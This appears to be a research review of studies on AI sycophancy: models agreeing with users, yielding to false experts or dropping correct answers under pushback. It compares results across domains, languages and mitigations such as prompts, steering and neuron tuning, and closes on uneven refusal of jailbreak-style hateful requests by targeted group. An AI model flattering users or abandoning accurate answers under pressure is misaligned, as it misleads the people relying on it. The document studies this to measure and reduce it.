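Anthropic looked for the kinds of pushback that led to sycophantic answers, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then built synthetic relationship scenarios around them. During training, Claude gave two responses to each scenario, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well each response followed the company's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave.

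The company tested two of the resulting models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview, on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Users had shared these conversations through the feedback button. Using a technique called prefilling, the company gave each new model part of a conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies itself. Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation, so a sycophantic start makes it harder for Claude to be frank later.

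Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on relationship guidance. Both new models also improved on guidance overall. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy but the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

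Anthropic does not claim that the relationship training reduced sycophancy, because many things change between two generations of a model and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new data. The choice of test conversations may also favour the new models. Earlier models had failed in all of these conversations, and some of those failures probably happened by chance and would not recur if the same model were tested again. A lower rate for guidance as a whole also does not show that Claude became less sycophantic about spirituality, because that domain contributes little to the total.

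### Equal pressure in six domains

Real users choose their subjects and how hard they argue, so the domains in Anthropic's data differ in more than subject matter. Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of six domains the same mix of tests. In each of their 500 scenarios, a language model plays a user, and it and the assistant send five messages each. A plan sets out what the user wants and which arguments or pressure they can use, but the simulated user reacts to what the assistant writes.

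For example, a team lead might insist that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and ask for a draft complaint. The assistant fails if it starts calling the delay deliberate merely because the team lead demands support. It also fails if it still refuses to call the delay deliberate after the team lead shows it a message in which the colleague admits this.

Of the 500 scenarios, 390 target sycophancy. A model judge grades each conversation from 1 to 4, where 1 is a pass and 2 to 4 are failures. The judge's agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 on a validation set and 0.63 on a separate test set. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.60.

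With an ordinary system prompt, the standing instructions an assistant receives before a conversation, failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average rates across the eight models were 57% for family, friends and social life, 56% for intimate relationships, 56% for work and careers, 40% for health, finance and law, and 30% for science and technology. The overall mean of 47% implies roughly 45% for the remaining domain (beliefs, culture and society). With about 65 sycophancy scenarios per domain, the benchmark can't distinguish 57% from 56%, but the gap between these domains and science is much too large to be chance. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the ranking was consistent across models.

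The failure rate barely changed with the severity of the situation. It was 46.5% in scenarios with trivial stakes and a receptive user, and 48.6% in those with severe consequences and an insistent user. Grouping the conversations only by severity would have made sycophancy look uniform.

### Why the absolute rates are high

The scenarios are harder than a random sample of conversations. For each combination of domain, severity and tested rule, Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidate scenarios, tried both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and kept the one the model failed. If it failed both or neither, they kept one at random.

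Suppose that the model fails a candidate with probability p, and that a scenario it fails once it will always fail. The scenario they keep is then one that it fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)².

With p = 24%, this is 42%, which is DeepSeek's actual failure rate on the finished benchmark. If instead every scenario were equally hard and failures were pure chance, picking the failed candidate would have no effect on later runs, and the rate before selection would also have been 42%. The true rate before selection was probably between 24% and 42%. When Pulipaka and colleagues ran 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with each of three models, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios had the same result every time.

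This kind of selection can also widen the gaps between domains. If failures were fully repeatable, rates of 15% and 35% would become 28% and 58%. The selection would not change DeepSeek's order of domains, because the formula always gives a higher result for a higher p. For the other models, the effect depends on how often they fail the same scenarios as DeepSeek. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for which domains are worst than for how often users will encounter sycophancy in them.

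### What happened to warmth

Pulipaka and colleagues then replaced the ordinary system prompt with one that told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in all eight models, by 24 to 57 percentage points. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell from 64% to 7%.

The other 110 scenarios test whether the assistant acknowledges what a user has shared, describes it accurately and leaves the user's decisions to the user. The benchmark calls this calibrated validation. For example, if a user believes that the earth is flat and their friends have just humiliated them for it, the assistant should say both that the earth is round and that the humiliation sounds painful. Every model failed these scenarios more often under the accuracy prompt, and the increase was statistically significant in five.

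| Model | Sycophancy, ordinary prompt | Sycophancy, accuracy prompt | Validation failures, ordinary prompt | Validation failures, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% | 7.3% | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% | 0.8% | 26.4% | 40.0% |

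The new failures were also concentrated in the domain with the most sycophancy. Under the accuracy prompt, the models failed to respond properly to the person in 33% of the scenarios about family and friends, but in only 11% of those about science and technology. Scenarios about work and careers had nearly as much sycophancy as those about family and friends, but the models failed in this other way in only 13% of them. An evaluator who measured only sycophancy would see that the problem was nearly solved in the family and friends scenarios, where it had been largest, but would miss that a third of the users there now got a cold or dismissive reply.

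A third prompt reduced the conflict between the two goals. It asked for firmness on facts together with proportionate warmth, and it cut sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without a significant change in validation failures. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned the prompt by hand to their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

### Exam questions and false experts

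Exam questions have known correct answers, so no judge has to decide how much agreement the facts support, as one would for a conversation about a family quarrel. *PARROT* (Çelebi, El Hussieni and Ezerceli, 2025) tested 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 academic and professional domains. Each model answered every question twice, the second time after reading a supposed expert's claim that a particular wrong option was right. On medical questions, for example, the expert was an experienced physician. The follow rate is the share of questions on which the model then chose the expert's wrong option.

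The share of cases in which a model followed the false expert ranged from 3.6% for GPT-5 (released in 2025) to 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B (a small open model). For GPT-4, from 2023, it was 80%. The table shows the rates in some of the domains for three OpenAI models.

| Domain | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 9.0% | 15.0% | 98.0% |
| Professional law | 8.0% | 13.0% | 93.0% |
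| International law | 5.0% | 11.7% | 94.2% |
| Anatomy | 3.0% | 7.5% | 66.4% |
| Philosophy | 2.0% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| Abstract algebra | 2.0% | 8.1% | 85.9% |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.0% | 6.0% | 43.0% |

All five models for which Çelebi and colleagues give results by domain followed the expert most often on global facts. Four of them did so least often on elementary mathematics, but the small Qwen model followed the expert on 97% of those questions. The paper also sorts the domains into risk classes, with follow rates above 85% in the highest class, and describes these rates as averages over all models. The rates fit GPT-4 rather than the average, since the mean follow rate of the 22 models is only about 38%.

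GPT-5's 9% on global facts is weak evidence on its own. Most domains have only about 100 questions, so even if its true rate were 3.6% in every domain, at least one domain would show 9% or more about one time in eight. But global facts came last for all five models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The expert's wording also differed by domain, so some of the differences may come from how persuasive each claim sounded.

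The follow rate can also overstate sycophancy, because it counts cases where the model had already chosen the wrong option before the expert suggested it. GPT-5 chose the expert's wrong option 47 times, but it had already chosen that option in 35 of these cases. Only 12 of its 1,302 answers (0.9%) changed to match the expert, compared with 71% for GPT-4. A high follow rate in a domain may therefore reflect sycophancy in GPT-4 but errors that GPT-5 would make anyway.

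In the conference version, Çelebi and colleagues added 100 harder science questions with open-ended answers. Without any pressure, GPT-5 got 58% of them right, compared with 92% of the original questions. Its follow rate on the new questions was 14%. Çelebi and colleagues suspect that models give in more when they know less, but the format of the questions had also changed.

### The same opinions in 38 languages

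The studies so far used English or did not separate languages. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) translated prompts on 33 topics into 37 other languages and tested six open models with 7 to 24 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants. Each prompt states an opinion and asks for agreement. In one, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and wants to hear that smart people do this.

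The models did not write replies, because their writing in rarely used languages can be too poor to grade. Shah and colleagues gave them two fixed replies, one that agreed and one that declined or disagreed, and computed how probable the model found each:

score = (1/N) × [log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(t_N)],

where t₁ to t_N are the reply's tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes, and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by N stops longer replies from scoring lower merely because they are longer. A case counts as sycophantic if the agreeing reply has the higher score.

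The languages fall into three tiers. The 19 well-resourced ones, such as Spanish and Chinese, have large amounts of training text, and the 14 low-resource ones, such as Hindi and Tamil, have less. Five others, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions. The last two columns below show how many percentage points higher the rate was in these five languages than in the well-resourced ones.

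| Model | Well-resourced | Low-resource | Almost absent | Gap, neutral topics | Gap, safety-critical topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
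| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages, has an average sycophancy rate of about 25% across all 38 languages, but its rate is 57% in the five that are almost absent from training data.

The gap between languages was about the same for safety-critical topics, such as illegal plans, drug use and revenge, as for neutral ones like food and entertainment. Shah and colleagues conclude that models offer no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages, but the gaps can be equal even when the rates differ. If a model agreed less often about crime than about food in Spanish, and both rates rose by 20 points in Lao, it would still agree less often about crime. The stronger evidence is that several models preferred the agreeing reply in more than 70% of safety-critical cases in languages like Khmer and Lao.

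Shah and colleagues argue that models learn to resist harmful requests mainly in English, and that this training carries over poorly to languages whose words break into many tokens. The general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages with more tokens per word. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which split Indian scripts into fewer tokens, showed almost no increase in sycophancy in the low-resource tier, where most languages are South Asian. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but Sarvam-M also had more training data in those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tokenization from that of training data.

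The forced choice makes the highest rates hard to interpret. A model choosing at random would score 50%, and four of the six models scored between 45% and 57% in the five least-covered languages. These models may have been unable to tell the replies apart in those languages, rather than more inclined to agree. Agreeing replies also tend to repeat the user's words, which could lead a model that barely knows the language to assign them a higher probability.

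### Comparing the results

The absolute rates can't be compared across these studies. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 49% of the FIGS scenarios, while Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of real guidance conversations with earlier Claude models. FIGS selects hard cases and keeps up the pressure for five user messages. Only 6% of the sycophantic passages that its judge quoted were in the assistant's first reply. *PARROT* and the language study examine only a single response, so they would miss sycophancy that develops later.

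Both studies of extended conversations found that close relationships are among the worst domains. Together, they also help to rule out the explanations that this result comes only from users arguing more about relationships or only from judges misclassifying warmth as sycophancy. FIGS addresses the first explanation by varying severity and pressure in the same way in every domain. The second matters because some benchmarks, such as ELEPHANT (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), count emotional validation as sycophancy, which would tend to raise the rate wherever users talk about their feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues tested ELEPHANT's validation scorer on 50 pairs of equally warm replies, in which one reply reached a justified conclusion and the other simply agreed with the user. The scorer flagged all 50 justified replies and 48 of the agreeing ones. Their own judge flagged none of the justified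 replies and 48 of the agreeing ones, and family and friends was still the worst domain when they used it.

In FIGS, work and careers are about as bad as intimate relationships, but in Anthropic's data career guidance is among the seven domains that average 5% to 7%. The FIGS scenarios may involve more disputes among colleagues over blame and credit, while many real users may want help with a job application. If so, conflict between people predicts sycophancy better than whether the subject is love or work, and an evaluator should group career conversations by whether they involve a dispute.

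Spirituality is harder to rank. It has the highest rate in Anthropic's study, at 38%, but FIGS has no separate domain for it, and the nearest equivalent, beliefs, culture and society, falls in the middle. Chance is unlikely to explain such a high rate, since even 500 conversations would give an interval of only about four points either side. The judge's standard is a more serious uncertainty. When someone asks what a tarot card means for their marriage, it isn't clear whether an assistant that answers in tarot's terms is being sycophantic or just answering the question. Careful graders could disagree, and the measured rate depends on how the judge decides such cases.

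The choice of grader affects measured sycophancy even when there is a reference answer. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test in which a user disputes a model's answers to 400 questions in mathematics and medicine. GPT-4o counted 93 answers as sycophantic. Given the same answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash counted 40. The difference of 13 percentage points is about half the gap between the best and worst domains in FIGS.

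A checkable answer seems to make sycophancy less likely. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that an assistant can rely on facts in technical subjects, while a quarrel offers only feelings, loyalties and one person's version of events. But the model must be able to work out or recall the answer. Every question in *PARROT* has a correct answer, yet GPT-4 followed the false expert on 86% of the abstract algebra questions, compared with 2% for GPT-5. The worst domains can therefore differ between models even when the questions are the same.

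## Do sycophancy mitigations work in every domain?

As the first section showed, a mitigation can lower both the average and the worst-group rate of sycophancy while making a model more sycophantic in one domain. Suppose an assistant's conversations are split equally among six domains, and a new system prompt changes its sycophancy rates as follows.

| Domain | Before | After | Change in points |
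|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 40% | 15% | −25 |
| Spirituality | 30% | 15% | −15 |
| Careers | 30% | 15% | −15 |
| Health | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Money | 20% | 10% | −10 |
| Law | 10% | 25% | +15 |

The average falls from 25% to 15%, and the worst-group rate falls from 40% to 25%. But law has gone from the best domain to the worst. The two worst-group rates don't show this, because 40% is the old rate for relationships and 25% is the new rate for law.

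An evaluator should therefore report both the worst-group rate after the mitigation, here 25%, and the largest increase within a single domain, here 15 points. A developer who has promised to keep every domain below 30% needs the first figure, while someone who uses the assistant only for legal questions cares about the second, because the assistant now flatters them two and a half times as often.

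The worst change is always at least as large as the change in the worst level, because the domain that is worst after the mitigation started at or below the old worst level. If the worst level rises from 40% to 45%, some domain must have risen by at least 5 points. But a fall in the worst level doesn't guarantee that no domain got worse. In the example, the worst level fell by 15 points while the rate in law rose by 15.

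The largest of several observed changes tends to overstate the true change, just as an observed minimum tends to be too low. With 200 conversations per domain before and after, the simultaneous 95% interval for the change in law would run from about 5 to 25 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain it.

### How small a group can be and still benefit

Medical and social researchers have the same problem when a treatment helps on average but harms some people. Jeong and Namkoong (2020) propose a measure of this harm, the worst-case treatment effect, in *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations*. When lower outcomes are better, it is the highest average change in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the population. The calculation is like that of the worst-case subpopulation score, but it averages changes instead of levels, starting with the most harmful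 change.

| Minimum share α | Worst subpopulation | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | Law | +15 |
| 1/3 | Law and health | +2.5 |
| 1/2 | Law, health and money | −1.7 |
| 1 | All six domains | −10 |

For shares between a sixth and a half, the effect in the example is

WTE(α) = (1/α) × [15/6 − 10 × (α − 1/6)] = 25/(6α) − 10.

This is zero at α = 5/12, so the mitigation reduces average sycophancy in every subpopulation that the domains can define and that makes up more than about 42% of traffic. Smaller subpopulations may not benefit. Jeong and Namkoong recommend looking for this crossing point when there is no obvious choice of α.

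A small average benefit can disappear in a very large subpopulation. In one of Jeong and Namkoong's examples, negative effects are beneficial, and the effect varies between kinds of people according to a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Over the worst-affected 90% of the population, the average effect is harmful, at about +0.1. (They print 0.184, but their formula gives 0.095.) Leaving out the 10% who benefit most would therefore reverse the conclusion, even though the treatment harms only about 46% of people. An average benefit is assured only for subpopulations that make up about 95% or more of the population.

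Evaluators can give the same prompts to a language model with and without a mitigation, whereas medical researchers normally see each patient either with or without the treatment and must estimate the other outcome. Each group of prompts must still be large enough to average out random variation between responses. Otherwise, the mitigation will seem harmful on a few prompts because the model happened to answer them badly when it was applied.

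### Asking the model to consider the opposite

A system prompt is the easiest mitigation to apply. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) compared a plain instruction not to be sycophantic with a prompt that makes a model consider how it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. They tested six models on 500 prompts from each of three datasets: moral conflicts posted on Reddit, pairs of answers from which the model picks the better one, and contested debate questions such as whether video games make children smarter.

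To measure sycophancy, they add a remark to each prompt, such as "It is certainly the case" or "It is certainly not the case". The remark contains no evidence, so it should not affect the answer. For debate questions, the score is

S = log₁₀ {[P(yes, if the user leans yes) + τ] / [P(yes, if the user leans no) + τ]},

where τ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. If a model answers yes to 60% of questions when the user leans towards yes and 30% when the user leans towards no, S is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30. A score of zero means that the remark has no effect, and a negative score means that the model tends to contradict the user.

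Without mitigation, models differed in which dataset they were most sycophantic on. Mistral Large 3 averaged 1.35 when picking the better answer, 0.52 on moral conflicts and about 0.39 on debates. Llama 4 Scout was most sycophantic on debates, scoring 0.64. But the ratio can exaggerate such differences. One of the twelve scores averaged to get Mistral's 1.35 is 5.97, which arises when a model never chooses an answer the user has rejected. In that case, the size of the score depends mainly on the arbitrary constant τ.

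The counterfactual prompt begins with ten worked examples. In each, the model responds to the user's suggestion, considers the opposite suggestion, reasons from general knowledge, answers as if the user had expressed no view, and then gives a final answer. The table shows scores on debate questions when the user claims to be certain. The scores without mitigation are averages over four phrasings of the remark.

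| Model | No mitigation | Counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.35 | −0.37 |

With the prompt, four of the six models scored close to zero. Gemma was still more than twice as likely to say yes when the user leaned that way. Haiku already tended to contradict users who were certain, and the prompt did not change this. When the user said that something was "probably" the case, the prompt made Haiku more contrary, moving its average score from about zero to −0.24. The earlier average was near zero only because Haiku's scores for different phrasings, which ranged from −0.39 to 0.32, cancelled out.

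The worked examples may contribute to this overcorrection. In all ten, the first answer contradicts the user, although the final answer agrees with the user in five.

The plain instruction was much less reliable than the counterfactual prompt. It increased sycophancy in Llama, made Haiku contradict users more often, and helped least when the user was certain, which is when sycophancy was strongest. But the counterfactual prompt let models reason before answering, while the plain instruction required a single-token answer. Some of the counterfactual prompt's advantage may therefore come from reasoning of any kind rather than from considering the opposite.

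Bhalla and Gligorić also tried the debate examples on the other two datasets. Sycophancy fell for most models, which suggests that a mitigation doesn't need examples from every domain. There were again exceptions when models picked the better of two answers. Haiku overcorrected, and Gemma became more sycophantic when the user said an answer was probably right.

A model that ignored users completely would also score zero. To check for this, Bhalla and Gligorić gave Claude Sonnet evidence for or against the claims in 100 debate questions, and it still changed its answers in response. They did not report this check for the other models or datasets.

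### Retraining 3% of the neurons

Training can change a model's behaviour without instructions in every prompt, but it may also alter behaviour the developer wants to keep. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried to limit these side effects by training only the neurons most closely associated with sycophancy.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. They trained a simple classifier on these features to distinguish sycophantic responses from others. They then traced the classifier's largest weights back to about 3% of the neurons in the relevant parts of the model and trained only those neurons. In the training examples, the user states a false belief while asking a factual question, and the target response does not go along with the belief.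 A penalty kept the model's outputs close to those of the original model.

O'Brien and colleagues tested two versions of Gemma 2, a 2024 model family, on questions where the user's stated background suggests which opinion they want to hear. The table shows how often each model preferred the sycophantic answer. "Synthetic data" is an older method that trains the model on artificial examples in which a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

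| Subject | 2B, original | 2B, neuron tuning | 2B, synthetic data | 9B, original | 9B, neuron tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language technology | 91.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 79.7% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 49.1% | 74.2% | 86.1% |
| Macro average | 77.3% | 59.9% | 59.3% | 90.5% | 76.8% |

In O'Brien and colleagues' results, sycophancy on politics rose after neuron tuning, by 29 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, although they write that it fell on all three subjects. The macro average and the worst level both fell, so the pattern in these real models is the same as in the six-domain example.

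On the smaller model, the two methods produced almost the same average sycophancy rate across subjects, about 60%, and almost the same rate on the worst subject, about 80%. But only synthetic data avoided increasing sycophancy on any of the three subjects. An evaluator who computed only the average and the worst rate would have no reason to prefer it. This advantage did not carry over to the larger model, where synthetic data changed none of the three rates by more than half a percentage point.

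Even the improvements are uncertain. The tuned 2B model scored 50.0% and 50.2% on the subjects where it improved. As in Shah and colleagues' language study, rates this close to 50% may only mean that the model could not tell the two answers apart.

Results on other kinds of sycophancy were also mixed. Both tuned models copied the user's position less, but were more accepting of delusional statements. On a small test of open-ended prompts, the larger model chose the sycophantic reply in 12 of 27 cases, up from 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

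### Steering a model away from agreement

Developers can also use activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it writes a response and requires no training. They average the activations that precede agreement and those that precede disagreement, then subtract the first average from the second. Adding a multiple of this difference during generation makes the model disagree more. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) asked whether steering reduces only sycophantic agreement or agreement in general.

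Buchan presented both sides of 25 topics, because a model that rejects every claim would get a perfect score on a test in which every user is wrong. For example, a user might claim in one conversation that cats are better than dogs, and in another that dogs are better than cats. Another topic was whether the earth is flat or round. He counted the model as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with each side more than 60% of the time.

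The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. On sycophantic topics, steering cut agreement by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, by 14% in one of Buchan's comparisons and 20% in another. The steered model was less likely to affirm that the earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism. Its agreement with the false versions of these claims was already close to zero, so a test that used only false claims would have shown no harm.

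The harm from steering depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, the model was instructed to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, it agreed with only 5% of the claims on the sycophantic topics, so a mitigation had little to fix. Yet steering at half the original strength reduced its agreement with correct claims from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of only 3% with the casual prompt. A developer who measured the benefit in casual conversations and then applied the steering everywhere would therefore do more harm with neutral prompts, even though they needed it less.

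Buchan predicted how much steering would affect each topic from the lower of the model's two agreement rates, which is high only if the model agrees with both sides. This rate correlated at 0.88 with the size of the steering effect on the original topics and at 0.84 on 12 new ones. The ethics of zoos was an exception. The model often agreed with both sides, so the predicted drop was 72%, but the actual drop was 24%.

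The model's activations differed between sycophantic and factual agreement, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. Other ways of choosing the direction might be more selective. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) took their directions from examples that included honest agreement with correct users. For sycophancy, they found that a direction learned by a classifier steered better than a difference of averages like Buchan's, although they attribute part of this result to the data. Buchan's results also may not carry over to other models. In Mistral-7B, the same method reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, which was too little for a useful test of side effects.

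### Sycophancy or lack of knowledge?

If a model abandons its answer when a user objects, it may have had the relevant knowledge but deferred to the user, or it may have lacked that knowledge. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) tested whether these failures need different mitigations. They gave three models multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. For each language, they used 100 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 100 from Global MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects.

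Each model first answered without pressure. The user then objected in one of four ways, for example by saying that most people disagree or that it would mean a lot to them if the model reconsidered. Pokharel and Agrawal sorted the results by whether the first answer was right and whether the model changed it.

| First answer | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Robust | True sycophancy |
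| Wrong | Honest uncertainty | Uninformed deference |

They then tried four mitigation prompts. The next table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer without mitigation, and how much each prompt changed that rate, in percentage points.

| Model and dataset | No mitigation | Plain instruction | Third-person framing | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
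| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 48.6% | +3.5 | +1.8 | −22.0 | −22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 63.7% | −4.0 | +13.5 | −28.0 | −22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 35.3% | −13.1 | −19.1 | −24.9 | −26.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 42.5% | −26.0 | −11.3 | −32.9 | −34.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, TruthfulQA | 21.4% | −16.4 | −5.3 | −14.7 | −18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, MMLU | 23.4% | −14.2 | +0.1 | −13.2 | −16.4 |

Both reasoning prompts helped in all six cases. The plain instruction worked about as well for GPT-5.4 mini but hardly at all for Llama, which fits what Bhalla and Gligorić found with other models. Third-person framing did poorly because the prompt tells the model that others think its answer may be wrong and asks it to reconsider, which adds pressure instead of removing it.

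Some of the benefit of reasoning in English may come from better knowledge. On MMLU, reasoning in English raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy without pressure from 79.5% to 87.8%. On TruthfulQA, accuracy without pressure fell slightly, so better knowledge can't explain the improvement there.

The effect also depended on the type of failure. Averaged over models and datasets, reasoning in English reduced answer changes by 31 points in cases of true sycophancy, 23 in uninformed deference and 14 in honest uncertainty. Pokharel and Agrawal also report a 19-point reduction in robust cases, which they define as cases where the model did not change its answer. The rate of changes in those cases could not have fallen, so they must have grouped the cases in some other way for this comparison, which makes the differences between types hard to interpret.

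Choosing the best prompt for each type gained almost nothing over using the best single prompt. For Llama on TruthfulQA, the best single prompt reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers to 26.05%, and choosing by type reduced it to 25.77%. The largest gain in any of the six cases was 0.39 points, because the same prompt was usually best for every type. A developer could not get even this gain in ordinary use, because identifying the type requires knowing the correct answer. Choosing the prompt for each model matters more, since the best prompt for all four types was step-by-step reasoning in Llama and reasoning in English in Qwen.

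Separating the types reveals a possible downside of mitigation. When a model's first answer was wrong and it changed that answer, it switched to the correct one in roughly 40% to 45% of cases. On TruthfulQA, objections made Llama abandon a correct answer in 23% of all trials, but led it to a correct one in about 17% to 19%. A mitigation that only makes a model keep its first answer would prevent both kinds of change. To find out whether the user is better off, an evaluator should compare the accuracy of final answers as well as count changes.

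Pokharel and Agrawal do not report the prompts' effects by language, although sycophancy without the prompts differed greatly between languages. On TruthfulQA, Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers in English and 10% in Japanese. Reasoning in English lowered its overall rate to 8.6%, but the rate in Japanese could still have risen.

### When training for one thing changes another

Developers may also change sycophancy by accident. In group alignment, they train or instruct a model to answer as members of a certain demographic group would. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured seven kinds of sycophancy in four open models before and after aligning them to 13 American groups, such as Democrats, women and people on low incomes. These are groups whose opinions the models learned, not topics of conversation, so the results don't show how sycophancy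 varies by topic.

The three methods were a prompt that names the group, ordinary fine-tuning on opinions that most members of the group share, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. The tests for sycophancy contained no sign of the user's background.

DPO made models better at predicting every group's opinions, but by unequal amounts. The accuracy gap between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, even though both had the same amount of training data. The side effects also differed. On Reddit posts whose authors other readers had judged to be in the wrong, three of the four models affirmed the author more after alignment to Democrats, while all four did so less after alignment to Republicans. Models aligned to Democrats were also less likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged.

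Averaging the seven measures hid much of this. Let Δ₁, …, Δ₇ be the changes, each divided by its standard deviation so that they are comparable. Zhao and colleagues compare

|Δ₁ + … + Δ₇| / 7 with (|Δ₁| + … + |Δ₇|) / 7.

Increases and decreases cancel in the first expression, but the second counts every change regardless of direction. Across 156 combinations of model, group and method, the second number was on average twice the first. Of the 52 models trained with DPO, 9 had a net change of less than a quarter of a standard deviation even though at least one measure had moved by more than one standard deviation. These 9 models would appear unchanged by alignment on an overall sycophancy score.

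However, a model can affirm people more without deferring to them more. A model trained on a group's views about family duty may side with the person who wrote a post because it has learned those views. Zhao and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups may come from chance in training. This is less likely for the political results, which agree across the four models.

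### Which benefits are uniform?

Prompts that make a model reason come closest to working uniformly. They reduced sycophancy in all six combinations of model and dataset in the multilingual study, and in most models on each of the three datasets in *SWAY*, with Haiku and Gemma as the exceptions. Neuron tuning reduced sycophancy on average, but sycophancy on politics rose in both models. Steering reduced sycophancy on the topics where it was common, but led to fewer correct answers on others. FIGS showed a similar trade-off between accuracy and warmth. Anthropic's retraining may have helped in every domain, but the company had no version without the retraining for comparison.

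Even a perfect record on a few domains is limited evidence about the rest. If an evaluator draws n domains at random, measures them without error and finds harm in none, then with 95% confidence the share of all domains that the mitigation harms is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a mitigation works in every domain tested, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of domains where it fails is 63% for three domains, 39% for six and 14% for twenty. These bounds assume that domains are drawn at random, which benchmark designers do not do, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. Of the datasets used to test the reasoning prompts, only the Reddit posts resemble the personal conversations in which sycophancy is most common. Even in that test, the model gives a one-word verdict on someone else's post, and no user argues back over several messages.

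## Do refusals and other behaviours hold across languages, targeted groups and wordings?

A model that refuses to write hateful text about one group of people may agree to write it about another. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending 14 models from 2024 and 2025 the same 43,961 requests, in English and Portuguese, for hateful content about 16 groups, including Black people, Muslims, women and people with disabilities. The requests were designed to get past safeguards, and any response that did not supply the hateful content counted as a refusal. Within a single model, the refusal rate differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups.

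Each group had about 2,000 requests per language, with the same mix of settings and techniques. But each request started from a different hateful statement about the group, so some of the difference may come from the statements rather than from which group was targeted. A blunt insult, for example, is easier to recognise than an insinuation. Chance explains little of the difference, because the 95% intervals extended at most 2.5 points either side of the estimates.

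The table shows how far each group's refusal rate was from the average, in percentage points, for the groups tested in both languages.

| Group targeted | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 | +4.9 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Muslims | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Jewish people | +1.2 | +4.4 |
| Native peoples | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Women | −3.4 | +0.5 |
| People with disabilities | −8.1 | −4.1 |

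In English, the models also protected Mexicans well and Chinese people poorly, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. Many safety tests put all such requests into one category, such as "identity hate", so they would miss these differences.

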